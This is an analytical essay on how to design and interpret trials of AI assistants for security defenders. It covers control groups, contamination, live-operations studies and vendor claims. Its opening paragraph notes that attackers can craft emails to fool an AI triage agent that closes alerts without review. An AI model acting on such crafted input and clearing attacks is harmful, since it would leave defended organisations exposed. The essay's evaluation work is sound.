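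Attackers make the problem worse because they can look for the AI's weaknesses. Nothing suggests that anyone wrote the emails in Bono's sample to fool this particular agent. Once an agent closes emails without review, attackers have a reason to write emails that fool it. If they find a message that it clears, they can send it to every organisation that uses the same product. Human analysts make more mistakes, but they don't all make the same ones. Testing the AI alone on only ordinary cases could therefore make it look safer than it would be once attackers adapted to it.

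Some decisions also need a person who is accountable for them. Loconte and colleagues note strong opposition to leaving legal decisions to machines, and a company may likewise want a named employee to approve a risky DNA order or shut down a hospital's network. Uplift is then still the right measure of whether to give that person an AI, while the AI-alone score shows how much accuracy, if any, the organisation loses by having a person decide.

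### What a trial should report

When an AI agent can do the whole task, a defender trial should report scores for people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. It should use the same cases, graders and AI version throughout. Goh and colleagues met most of these conditions by mixing GPT-4's answers with the physicians' before grading.

The report also needs to describe how the researchers set up the AI, since the same model can score very differently in different setups. Sonnet 4.5 solved 12 of the 17 contest puzzles in one agent framework and 3 in another. Gemma 4 31B scored 3.2 on RPC when it had to fetch the code with tools and 6.8 when it received all the decompiled code at once. An AI-alone score therefore partly measures the skill of the people who wrote the prompt and chose the tools. Researchers could run the AI twice, once with their own best setup and once with prompts written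 by typical analysts. The gap would show how much of the difference between C and A comes from prompting.

The trial should report how often people correct the AI's mistakes and how often they change its correct answers to wrong ones, because averages can hide both. For triage, it should report these rates separately for missed attacks and false alarms, as Bono did. It should also report which cases people reviewed and how long that took. A security team could then estimate whether reviewing every case, only the flagged ones or only the uncertain ones would suit its own mix of alerts.

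An AI-alone arm is easy to add to a study because it needs no extra participants, but it still needs enough cases. Goh and colleagues ran GPT-4 three times on six cases and estimated that it scored between 2 and 30 points higher than unaided physicians. Running it a hundred times on the same cases would show how consistent its answers were, but almost nothing about how it would do on new cases.

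## What should the comparison group be allowed to use?

The control group should have whatever resources people would use without the AI being tested. Those resources depend on the decision the trial is meant to inform, and changing them can change the measured uplift severalfold. Control groups are getting harder to run, because search engines now include AI answers and some people don't want to work without AI.

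### Five controls and the questions they answer

Practitioners disagree about what a control group should be allowed to use. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of an interview study, reports that some trials limited the control group to internet search or non-AI tools, while others allowed other software or access to human experts. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete long before AI coding assistants, so a trial of an assistant measures only what it adds to the earlier tools.

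| The control group has | The difference measures | Who needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Only the evidence, with no tools | What AI adds to unaided judgment | Researchers studying human skill |
| Internet search | What AI adds to looking things up | Anyone assessing people who lack specialist tools |
| The team's normal software | What the product adds to current work | A manager deciding whether to buy it |
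| An older or free AI | What the new model adds to AI people can already get | A developer or government deciding whether to release it |
| The same interface with the AI hidden | What the AI's advice adds, apart from the layout and other features | A designer deciding what to show |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Gipiškis et al.) asks researchers to justify their choice of comparison group and to make the groups identical except for the AI. If the AI group also gets a better screen layout or extra training, researchers can't separate the effect of those changes from the effect of the AI.

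Suppose each participant in a study investigates one staged break-in, and 80% of those using their normal security software and a new AI assistant find the cause. The researchers could compare this group with any of three control groups.

| Control group | Found the cause | Uplift | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet search only | 50% | 30 points | 36 |
| Normal security software | 65% | 15 points | 135 |
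| Normal software and a free chatbot | 76% | 4 points | 1,680 |

(The last column gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 0.05 threshold.)

The 30-point figure overstates the effect of AI, because half of it comes from security software that the control group lacks. The 15-point figure measures the assistant's benefit to a team without AI. A team that already uses the free chatbot would gain only four points by buying the assistant. The four-point figure also matters to a developer deciding whether to release the assistant's model, since defenders would lose little by continuing to use the chatbot.

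The most relevant control is therefore often the most expensive to test against. A company that wants an impressive result from a small trial has an incentive to choose a weak control, even if it reports everything accurately.

A control group whose tools are kept current can also hide long-term change. If each year's model raises scores by four points over the previous year's, five yearly trials could each report a small uplift while scores rise by 20 points in total. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this the "boiling frog" problem. Researchers can avoid it by repeating an older control alongside the current one, or at least reporting each group's actual score as well as the difference.

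### Separating the order of work from the advice

A third group can separate effects that a product combines, as in Bono's phishing trial. The Blind group saw emails in the agent's order but didn't see its advice. Comparing the Blind group with the Control group measures the effect of the order, and comparing it with the Aware group, which had both, measures the added effect of the advice.

Bono credits 83% of the productivity gain to the agent's filter, but that figure does not isolate the effect of email order because it mostly reflects the harmless emails that analysts skip. Isolating that effect would require comparing the Blind and Control groups on all 25 emails, but his paper gives full-queue results only for the Control and Aware groups.

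The order of the emails could matter even when analysts read all of them. Four of the Blind group's first five emails were malicious, but only one of the next 20 was. An analyst might become suspicious of every email after the early attacks, or relax during the long run of harmless ones.

The remaining 17% of the gain also includes more than the effect of the advice itself. Aware analysts knew that an AI had produced the verdicts, and Bono had told them how accurate it was. Paskov and colleagues warn that people's expectations of AI can affect their performance, and that researchers usually can't hide the AI from someone who has to use it. Researchers could test the effect of the AI label by giving another group the same verdicts but saying they came from ordinary software, though this would require deception.

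### Is a random queue a fair control?

The Control group's random order reasonably approximates how a team works if it reads every report as it arrives, but it could exaggerate the benefit for a team that already sorts or filters its reports.

Suppose a team's existing rules safely close half of the harmless emails. Analysts would then read 52 of the 93 emails. At the Control group's speed, this would take 119 minutes instead of 218, and they would find the same number of attacks. The agent's 6.5-fold productivity gain would shrink to about 3.6-fold.

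This example may overstate how well simple rules work. Employees had reported these emails from their inboxes, so the emails had already passed any filters the company used. Further rules might not remove many more, or might remove attacks along with the harmless mail.

Sorting emails without closing any of them saves no reading time, but it can help analysts reach attacks sooner. In the trial's 25-email queues, the average malicious email was in position 13 for the Control group and between positions 5 and 6 in the agent's order. A team that already sorts its reports well would gain less from the agent's order, so the best control for that team is its own sorting method, applied to the same emails.

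### Screening software belongs in both groups

In a trial of whether AI helps staff screen DNA orders, both groups should have the software that companies already use to compare ordered sequences with dangerous ones. Companies would keep using this software after buying an AI assistant, and nobody can reliably recognise a toxin gene by reading its letters.

Suppose a test includes 20 dangerous orders. Staff with the screening software catch 17, and staff with the software and an AI assistant catch 18. If a control group with only internet access catches 6, the trial could report that AI helped staff catch 12 more, even though 11 of those would be due to the ordinary screening software.

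An internet-only control makes sense if neither group has the screening software. The trial would then measure whether AI helps people without such software, such as staff at a new company that has not yet installed any. The researchers would still have to specify which websites the control group could use, because free public databases let anyone search for matching sequences.

Internet access is also a natural control for novice attackers, who don't have a DNA company's software. The control group's score can be useful by itself. According to METR, a trial of novices in a biology laboratory helped settle a disagreement about how much they could do without AI. Uplift over the internet in an attacker trial and uplift over professional software in a defender trial start from different baselines, so subtracting one from the other would not show which side gained more.

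### When the control group uses AI anyway

Contamination occurs when people in the control group use the AI that researchers meant to withhold, or a similar one. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected more cheating than in a drug trial, because people usually can't get a new drug outside the trial, but anyone can open a chatbot.

Whether AI use in the control group is a problem depends on what the study is trying to measure. In Microsoft's trial with IT administrators, a quarter of the control group said they had used another AI tool. That was appropriate if the trial aimed to measure what Copilot adds to the tools administrators would choose for themselves. If it aimed to compare Copilot with no AI, their AI use contaminated the control group and probably made Copilot look less useful.

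When AI use does contaminate the control group, researchers can estimate how much it diluted the effect. Suppose 90% of the AI group and 25% of the control group use AI, and the AI group scores 13 points higher. Being assigned to the AI group raised the share of people using AI by 65 percentage points, so the estimated effect of using it is

13 / (0.90 − 0.25) = 20 points

This estimate applies to people who used AI only because of their assignment. It assumes that the control group's AI was equally good and that assignment affected performance only through AI use. Gipiškis and colleagues recommend this type of estimate as a secondary check, with the plain comparison of the assigned groups as the main result. They also suggest tracking AI use with activity logs or screen recordings rather than relying on participants' own reports.

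The practitioners suggested ways to prevent contamination or detect it afterwards. Researchers can lend participants restricted laptops, block AI websites or keep the two groups apart. They can also offer an amnesty at the end, so that people can admit to using AI without losing their pay. Performance bonuses encourage realistic effort, but they also give the control group a reason to cheat.

Paskov and colleagues also list the option of excluding people who broke the rules, but this can introduce a new bias. Those who secretly used AI may have been the ones who found the task hardest. Excluding them would leave a stronger control group and make the AI look less useful. Researchers should therefore keep everyone in the main analysis and report the result without the rule-breakers as a separate check.

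AI can also reach the control group through colleagues. If an analyst with an AI assistant shares a useful query with someone in the control group, the control group improves too. Researchers can limit this by randomly assigning whole teams instead of individuals, but they then need many more people, because members of a team tend to perform alike.

Even if nobody breaks the rules, people who know they have been denied AI may behave differently. Gipiškis and colleagues warn that some may give up, which exaggerates the AI's benefit, while others may work harder to prove they don't need it, which hides the benefit. Bono avoided this by not mentioning AI to his Control group.

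*STREAM (ChemBio)* notes, in its provisional advice on trials with people, that participants given AI may forget they can still search the internet. The trial would then measure the effect of using AI instead of search, when it was meant to measure what AI adds to search. The standard also suggests training both groups to use AI, since training only one could teach that group something about the subject itself.

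Finally, the AI can change during the trial. One practitioner saw a model refuse more requests after an update, though its name stayed the same. If everyone receives an update at once, the groups remain comparable, but the result applies to a mixture of two systems. If some participants get it earlier, even people in the same group are testing different products. Paskov and colleagues report that researchers often can't see which version they are using, and suggest that developers guarantee a fixed version throughout a study. A free chatbot used by the control group needs the same guarantee.

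### METR's developer trials

METR's trials with software developers show that a control group without AI can become harder to run within a year. The developers were not security staff, but the same design would raise similar problems in studies of defenders.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 experienced developers to list real tasks from projects they already worked on, then randomly decided for each of the 246 tasks whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When it was not, they couldn't use chatbots or autocomplete powered by language models, but they could still use search engines, even though some of these use AI.

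Tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because it covers tools from February to June 2025 and developers who knew their projects very well.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Unlike the first trial, it estimated that tasks took less time with AI, by 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). But METR (2026) considers the results unreliable, mainly because more developers were opting out to avoid working without AI.

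In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers who did take part said they had also avoided submitting some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30, for a total saving of 25 hours. If the developer submits only the first 70, the trial will measure a saving of 10% instead of 25%. Random assignment can't correct this bias, because the other 30 tasks never enter the trial.

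After tasks were assigned, some developers were less likely to finish those on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the longest tasks, the recorded times without AI were too short, which would again hide some of AI's benefit. Developers also found it hard to report their time when they did other work while an AI agent was running.

METR thinks the true time saving is probably larger than its estimates, but has only weak evidence of how much larger. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* overstates the problem by reporting that METR could not repeat the experiment because developers refused. METR collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers and judged that the selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks.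 But the missing developers were probably the heaviest users of AI, and their results may matter most.

METR is considering several new designs. Shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. If the researchers set the tasks, developers can't hold any back. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI would also mean fewer withheld tasks, but more people might refuse to join, and the trial would be less precise.

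METR is also considering questionnaires, and according to The Next Web it published a survey in May 2026 instead of another trial. A survey doesn't require people to give up AI, but their answers can be wrong. Developers in the first trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

Most of the defender trials described above used fixed tasks, so analysts could not hold back the cases where they expected AI to help most. They could still decline to join or drop out after learning that they would have to work without it. Researchers should therefore report how many people refused to join and why, and how many left each group. More people may join a crossover trial, because everyone uses the AI in one of the rounds.

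### Should the control group still work without AI?

If a team already uses AI, there is a strong case against using a control group that works without it. A manager choosing between two assistants does not need to know how analysts would perform with neither. Banning AI also discourages its keenest users from taking part and requires close supervision. Those who do take part may be out of practice at working without AI. One of METR's developers compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If the control group performs badly because it is out of practice, the trial will overstate how much AI helps someone who never depended on it.

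Some questions require a control group without AI. Comparing against this group measures the total effect of AI, including the part that existing tools already provide. It also shows how well defenders would cope if an outage or an attack cut off their AI during an incident. For that purpose, the trial needs to capture the effect of defenders being out of practice at working without AI. Estimating net uplift also requires knowing how defenders perform without AI, because it compares a world where attackers and defenders both have AI with one where neither does.

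A control group without AI is less useful for tracking progress over many years, because analysts' ability to work without AI may change. Analysts trained in 2026, for example, may never have learned to do some tasks by hand. A lower score in the control group could then look like a larger benefit from AI. To check for this, researchers could give each year's control group some of the same cases and see whether scores fall over time.

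For most purchasing decisions, the main control group should use the team's current tools, including any AI it already uses. Researchers can add a smaller group without AI, preferably tested in a short, supervised session with fixed tasks. In the invented break-in example, comparing the new assistant with the free chatbot takes 1,680 people in each group. A third group with normal software and no AI would add at most 135 people, or about 4%.

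## Do laboratory gains appear in working security teams?

Companies that adopted Microsoft's Copilot assistant closed security incidents faster, and analysts given access to AI have tended to use it more over time. But these companies and analysts chose whether to use AI, so the evidence can't show how much of any improvement it caused. No published study appears to have measured whether AI helps a working team catch more intruders.

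### What a laboratory task leaves out

In Bono's phishing trial, every email had a known answer and came with a folder of evidence, and analysts lost a few points for a wrong verdict. Analysts at work have to find the evidence themselves. At the university security centre described in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, an analyst may look up a suspicious internet address, search the logs for the computer that contacted it, identify that computer and find its owner. Analysts there spend much of a shift copying details between systems, and only a small part of it deciding whether alerts are real attacks. A laboratory task that supplies the evidence could therefore understate how much time an AI agent would save.

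It could also overstate how accurate the AI would be. One manager interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* said that a language model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as possible data theft. Large encrypted transfers at night look suspicious to anyone who doesn't know the backup schedule. Elastic, which sells security software, found that the AI agents in its security centre were right only about 60% of the time when they had little information beyond the current alert.

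Live work is also harder to measure. Recorded times for closing an alert at the university ranged from 2.2 minutes to about five days, because they included time when analysts were handling other alerts or had gone home. And when an analyst closes a live alert as harmless, there is usually no answer key to check the decision against.

### Microsoft's customers with and without Copilot

Two Microsoft studies used records from live operations. The first, from November 2024, linked AI adoption to a 30% reduction in mean time to resolution, the average time from an incident's appearance to its closure. Microsoft uses this figure in its marketing for Security Copilot.

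Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in Live Operations*, linked adoption to improvements in four other measures. With AI, it took less time to classify a warning that confidential data might be leaving the company and to resolve conflicts between device policies. There were also 23% fewer alerts per incident, and analysts were less likely to have to reopen an incident.

The number of alerts per incident is hard to interpret. Security software groups related alerts into one incident, so a smaller number could mean that analysts stopped attackers after fewer steps. Microsoft gives this explanation in its marketing and says that Copilot "reduces" the number. But the number would also fall if adopters faced simpler attacks or switched off noisy detection rules.

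Fewer reopened incidents would be better evidence of careful work, but that result depends on which data the researchers included. Reopenings were 68% lower among adopters in the filtered data, but 19% lower in the unfiltered data, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Bono and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish cause and effect because of unobserved confounders, which are factors that influence both who adopts the AI and how well they perform. For example, a company with a large security budget may be more likely to buy Copilot and may already have more experienced analysts.

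An invented example shows how much the method of comparison can matter.

| Average hours to close an incident | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that adopted AI | 20 | 12 | −40% |
| Companies that did not | 30 | 24 | −20% |

The adopters were already faster before they had the AI, so comparing only the later figures, which show them 50% faster, overstates the AI's effect. Researchers can correct for this by comparing each group's change over time, a method called difference-in-differences. If the adopters had improved by the same 20% as everyone else, they would have reached 16 hours. They reached 12, so the estimated effect of the AI is a 25% reduction.

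This removes lasting differences between the companies and trends that affected them all equally, but not changes that happened only at the adopters. Suppose the adopters also hired more analysts that year, which by itself would have cut their time by a further 15%, to 13.6 hours. The AI's effect would then be only about 12%. The estimate can also be too low, for instance if companies buy AI because attacks on them are increasing.

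Researchers can adjust for anything they have recorded, such as a company's size or the severity of its incidents. Hiring, training and management changes are harder to find in security software's records. Bono and colleagues describe the improvements as robust, but testing several statistical models can't reveal bias from factors that all the models omit.

### Faster closure can mean hastier work

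The 30% reduction looks similar to the 23% time saving for professionals in the Copilot laboratory trial, but the two figures measure different things. The laboratory trial measured time spent working, while time to resolution includes time spent waiting for an analyst. A small change in the first can produce a large change in the second. If incidents arrive at random and one analyst handles them in turn, a standard queueing formula gives the average time to closure as

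working time per incident / (1 − share of time the analyst is busy)

Suppose each incident takes an average of one hour of work and the analyst is busy 90% of the time. The average incident then takes ten hours to close. If AI cuts the work to 54 minutes, the analyst is busy 81% of the time and the average falls to 4.7 hours. A 10% saving in work has more than halved the time to closure. (The formula assumes that the work per incident varies widely, as it often does in practice.)

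The average can also fall without anyone working faster. A team that handled ten serious incidents of ten hours each and 90 false alarms of ten minutes each would average 69 minutes per case. If a new detection rule added 100 more ten-minute false alarms, the average would fall to about 40 minutes, although the team would have more work and be no safer.

Even when analysts do close the same incidents sooner, they may be checking less. Three other measures could help distinguish better work from hastier work, but each has a problem.

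| Measure | Sign of hastier work | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reopened incidents | More of them | An incident closed by mistake stays closed if nobody looks at it again |
| Missed intrusions | More of them | The team can count only those that someone later discovers |
| Time intruders stay undetected | Longer | The average leaves out intruders whom nobody has found |

The average time that intruders stay undetected can rise because a team has improved. Suppose a team normally finds four intruders a year, each after five days. With AI, it also finds a fifth that it would otherwise have missed, who had been in the network for 180 days. The average rises from five days to 40. Teams should therefore report the number of intruders found and how long each had been there, as well as the average.

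### What 45 analysts asked GPT-4

The security company eSentire gave analysts access to GPT-4 from May 2023 to March 2024. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,090 queries from the 45 analysts who chose to take part. About 31% concerned computer commands, usually what a command did. Another 22% were requests for help writing or editing text, and 11% concerned code.

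CSIRO (2025), the Australian science agency that analysed the data, reports that only 4% of requests asked for a direct answer, such as whether something was malicious. It concludes that analysts preferred to gather evidence and decide for themselves. But the setup may have encouraged this, because GPT-4 had no access to the internet or to eSentire's systems, and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data. GPT-4 could explain a command but often lacked the information to determine whether that command was normal on a particular customer's network. Its explanations also pointed out suspicious behaviour, so analysts who asked only what a command did may still have received something close to a direct answer.

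Use of GPT-4 grew from fewer than ten queries a day in mid-2023 to more than 30 in early 2024. One analyst sent about 600 of the queries, while 34 of the 45 analysts used it lightly. The growth suggests that some analysts found GPT-4 worth using, but a few of the longer conversations seem to have been about CVs or performance reviews rather than security.

Singh and colleagues studied the analysts' behaviour, so they did not evaluate GPT-4's answers. They also did not compare these analysts with others who lacked access, or measure how many attacks the analysts caught. A CSIRO researcher said this way of working "frees up time", which is plausible, but the study did not test it.

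### An agent inside a university's security centre

Some researchers have joined security teams to see how analysts adopt AI. For *Non Disruptive Disruption*, two graduate students spent six months in a corporate security centre. In the university study, from September 2026, two doctoral students worked as analysts in the security centre for about 14 months and built an agent to investigate alerts and draft reports. The agent ran on relatively small language models hosted inside the centre, and it could read data but not change anything.

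From late April 2026, experienced analysts could use the agent on any alerts they chose. The study covers 108 alerts handled by six analysts, three of whom accounted for 100.

The analysts used the agent on only three alerts in the first four weeks. They didn't want to rely on its written findings, and one analyst repeated its searches by hand. The developers then made the agent attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted. In the last four weeks of the study, analysts used it on 48% of the centre's alerts. The screenshots probably helped, but by then the analysts were also more used to the agent, and the developers had improved the layout of its reports.

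Analysts reused at least some of the agent's text in 98 of their 108 reports, but agreed with its verdict in only 72. Combining the study's published counts gives this breakdown:

| Agent's verdict | Analyst closed it as benign | Uncertain | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 alerts) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40 alerts) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30 alerts) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts, 34 of them to a less serious rating. They often had good reason. Fifteen of the 26 uncertain alerts that they closed as benign came from the same rule, which detects services that make a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students commonly used such services, but the agent had no source for that information.

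The researchers suggest that their observations ease the concern that analysts will trust AI too much. Analysts edited the agent's reports, and one caught an invented web address by asking where it had come from. But they accepted all 38 benign verdicts, and in Bono's trial the reassuring verdicts were the ones that led analysts to miss attacks. These 38 verdicts may all have been correct, since most alerts are harmless, but only an independent investigation of the same alerts could confirm that.

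The evidence on time is also weak. The three main users' median times to close an alert were 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes. The researchers infer from these figures and the analysts' own estimates that the agent saved 30–50% of their time. The slowest of the three had estimated eight minutes for a routine alert without the agent and 20 to 30 for a complex one, so the agent could have sped up or slowed down that analyst, depending on the mix of alerts. The recorded times include interruptions, which makes the agent look slower than it was. If analysts chose alerts that suited the agent, the times would be shorter than on a typical queue.

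### What practitioners trust and what they fear

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, published in August 2026, covers a wider range of workplaces through interviews with 25 people at 17 organisations: seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers or security chiefs and three people who test defences by attacking them.

Most wanted people to keep making the important security decisions, but there were exceptions. One security chief, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, had already automated part of the response to "impossible traveller" alerts, which appear when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. Another team used a language model to analyse more than 300 phishing emails that had got past its spam filters, and the results pleasantly surprised its analyst.

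The practitioners considered over-reliance the most serious of the five risks the researchers asked about, ahead of invented facts. A few admitted they didn't always check the AI's output. One manager feared that people would skip a review because the tool had been working well, then skip more, until the AI was in effect making the decisions. Many still felt they had little choice but to adopt AI because of competition.

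A majority wanted AI to err towards false alarms, which a person could then rule out. The university's agent behaved somewhat like this, and the analysts there frequently downgraded its verdicts. This may be safer than closing too many alerts, but if most warnings turn out to be harmless, analysts could get used to dismissing them and miss a real one.

The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, so the first and last participants were probably describing quite different models. Some of the doubts may already be out of date, although a better model would still need a company's backup schedule.

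### How to run an experiment on live alerts

As of early October 2026, no security team appears to have published a randomized trial of an AI assistant or agent in live work. Such a trial should be possible, since Penda Health randomly assigned clinicians and METR randomly assigned developers' tasks during real work.

A security team could do something similar for each incident. Software would decide at random whether the AI helps, before any analyst has seen the incident, so analysts couldn't save the AI for the cases that suited it. All alerts from the same suspected attack would need the same assignment, because anything the AI found in one could help an analyst with the others.

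A busy team might handle enough incidents within days for this design to measure a change in speed. At the university, the middle half of the alerts took between 7 and 28 minutes to close. If times vary by about that much, a trial would need roughly 315 incidents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% time saving at the usual 0.05 threshold.

But the result could differ from the AI's effect on the team as a whole. If the AI saves time on half the incidents, analysts have more time for the other half and may handle those better too. They may also apply habits they picked up from the AI when working without it. Both effects would make the two groups of incidents look more alike.

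Randomizing entire teams avoids much of this problem. In a staggered rollout, also called a stepped-wedge trial, every team eventually gets the AI, in random order. If a company with 12 security teams gives the AI to three more teams each month, six teams have it in the second month and six don't. A wave of phishing that month should affect both groups about equally on average, so researchers can compare them without mistaking the wave for an effect of the AI.

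Managers may find this easier to accept than denying some teams the AI, particularly if the company couldn't train everyone at once. Microsoft could do the same with customers on a waiting list, as could a company like eSentire that monitors other companies' networks. The main weakness is that with so few teams, one serious breach could distort the results. Every team in this example would also have the AI after the fourth month, so the trial would reveal little about long-term effects.

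Neither design measures how many intrusions the analysts missed. To measure this, the researchers could add staged attacks, in which specialists imitate real intruders without doing damage. The researchers would know exactly what happened in each attack, so they could check whether the analysts noticed it, how long that took and whether they found every affected machine. The analysts would handle these attacks alongside their normal work, without knowing which were staged.

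Suppose analysts catch 60% of staged attacks without AI and 75% with it. A trial would need about 150 attacks in each group to detect this difference by the same standard as before. One team facing one staged attack a week would need almost six years, but 30 teams at the same rate could finish in ten weeks. A trial that randomizes whole teams would probably need more attacks.

The test attacks would have to vary, because analysts or the AI could learn to recognise a repeated one. A few people outside the team would also need to know about each test, so that they could step in before an analyst responded by, for example, shutting down a hospital's network.

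## How far can studies paid for by sellers be trusted?

A seller's trial can be good evidence about the exact comparison it made, but sellers usually claim more in their advertising. A company can get a favourable result without falsifying anything, by choosing the task, the control group and the headline figure.

Companies selling the AI ran or paid for five of the eight main trials in security work and code review. Microsoft ran four, and Dropzone AI, which sells an agent that investigates security alerts, commissioned the fifth. These five trials had 792 participants, about 90% of the total, while the three independent trials, by Tufano, Biolo, Basque and their colleagues, had 85. The best-known figures from live security work also come from Microsoft. Funding for clinical research is more mixed, since OpenAI paid for one of the two Penda Health studies and the Gates Foundation paid for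 the other.

### Dropzone's agent against two cloud consoles

*Beyond the Hype* (2025) describes the Dropzone trial and was published by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good practice in cloud security. In July and August 2025, researchers randomly assigned 148 people with varying experience of security work to investigate alerts with or without Dropzone's agent. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025), the control group used AWS GuardDuty and Microsoft Sentinel, two standard consoles for cloud alerts.

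Each participant investigated two alerts that had already passed triage. One concerned unauthorised access to files stored in Amazon's cloud. The other concerned a series of failed logins, which suggested someone was trying stolen passwords.

| | With the agent | Consoles only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decision, storage alert | 97% | 68% | 29 points |
| Correct decision, login alert | 85% | 63% | 22 points |
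| Average time, storage alert | 58 min | 105 min | 45% less |
| Average time, login alert | 30 min | 78 min | 61% less |

The accuracy figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) and the times from Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents*. Virtualization Review gives the control group's accuracy as 86% and 81%, which would cut the gains to 11 and 4 points, but those figures don't fit the alliance's headline range of 22–29%.

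If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% intervals for the gains in accuracy are roughly 18 to 40 points for the storage alert and 8 to 36 points for the login alert, so luck is unlikely to explain the gains. But two alerts are a very small sample of an analyst's work.

The trial may also have been unable to detect false alarms. It counted participants as accurate if they correctly decided whether an alert needed further action. Both alerts probably did, because the study concerned cases in which a person has to confirm a malicious finding. If so, an agent that recommended action every time would have scored 100%. The alliance's list of the full report's results includes no score for the agent alone, so it is unclear whether analysts improved on the agent's findings or just accepted them.

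The control group had no AI help. By mid-2025, an analyst could have asked a free chatbot what a log entry meant, so the gain over ordinary practice may have been smaller than the gain in the table.

The Cloud Security Alliance also says the agent made analysts more resistant to fatigue. Its researchers checked each answer for seven steps that experts considered essential. Between the first alert and the second, the number of steps covered fell by 29% in the control group and 16% in the agent group. But accuracy fell more in the agent group, by 12 points compared with 5 in the control group. The second alert may also have been harder or just different, and because the two alerts came in a fixed order, the effect of that can't be separated from tiredness.

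### How independent was it?

Dropzone AI calls this the first independent study of its kind, but says elsewhere that it commissioned the work. In its press release, the company describes the study as both independent and a partnership with the alliance (Dropzone AI, 2025). The two organisations' chief executives presented the results together in a Dropzone AI webinar, *AI in the SOC*.

The Cloud Security Alliance says its own analysts handled the data and Dropzone, a corporate member, had no influence on the content. This protects against slanted analysis, but less well against a study design that favours Dropzone, because even honest analysts can only report on the alerts and control group that the study used.

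### From 94% to "AI advocates"

One result from the study shows how a finding can change by the time it appears on a sales page. Participants gave their views on AI in security before and after the investigations.

| Where it appeared | Claim | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance's article | Attitudes started at 8.3 out of 10, and 94% of Dropzone users then viewed AI more positively | |
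| Cloud Security Alliance's page for the report | 94% of participants viewed AI more positively | The high starting score has gone, and the figure seems to cover both groups |
| Infographic in Virtualization Review | 100% of users called the tool efficient | Only praise for the product remains |
| Dropzone AI's blog | Users rated AI "94% more positively" | A share of people has become the size of a change |
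| Dropzone AI's sales page | 94% of "skeptical" analysts became AI "advocates" | People who began with a favourable view have become sceptics |

The sales page, Dropzone AI's *Beyond the Hype*, also promises "no vendor spin".

Dropzone doesn't say how many people answered the opinion questions, and the number may have been small. The percentages in its blog (100, 94, 88, 82, 53, 47, 12 and 6) are all possible with 17 respondents, after rounding. Some larger groups, such as 34 or 49, would also fit, but 74, half of the participants, would not.

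A seller's mistakes in describing a study don't always favor its product. Dropzone says that analysts with the agent were 22–29% more likely to reach the right conclusion, but those figures are percentage-point differences, and the alliance's data put the increase at 35–43%. Dropzone also writes that accuracy "climbed" from 68% to 97%, which suggests that the same analysts improved, but the scores come from two different groups.

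### Hack The Box's contest

Hack The Box, which sells cybersecurity training, compared teams using AI agents with human-only teams in NeuroGrid, a three-day hacking contest with 36 challenges held in November 2025. Its March 2026 report, *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, covers 120 teams with AI and 958 without. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, those with AI solved 27% of the challenges and human-only teams solved 16%.

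Hack The Box calls this a controlled comparison, but contestants chose which group to join. People who can set up a hacking agent may already be more skilled or more committed than the average contestant. More than half of the human-only teams solved nothing, which suggests that many were beginners or lost interest. A "team" could also be one person. In *Neurogrid CTF*, diemoeve describes competing alone and finishing in the top four of the human-only event.

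The contest may not have measured how much AI helps people. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes the AI side as a separate event in which agents competed autonomously. 0ca, who came fifth, mostly launched the agents and prompted them to continue when they stopped early, and worked more interactively with one on only five challenges. The models included Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex. For entrants like 0ca, the result is closer to a measure of what AI can do alone than of how much it helps people.

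Hack The Box described the challenges as offensive security problems, so they are also a poor guide to defence. Two of the nine categories, forensics and secure coding, were closer to defenders' work. AI teams had their smallest advantage in forensics, where their solve rate was 1.68 times the human teams', and their largest in secure coding, where it was 5.15 times.

The headline 3.2-fold advantage across all active teams is an average of ratios, so hard challenges that almost nobody solves can dominate it. For example, if AI teams solved one challenge 50% of the time and human teams 40%, and AI teams solved a harder one 5% of the time and human teams 1%, the ratios would be 1.25 and 5, which average 3.1. Yet AI teams would solve only about 1.3 times as many challenges overall.

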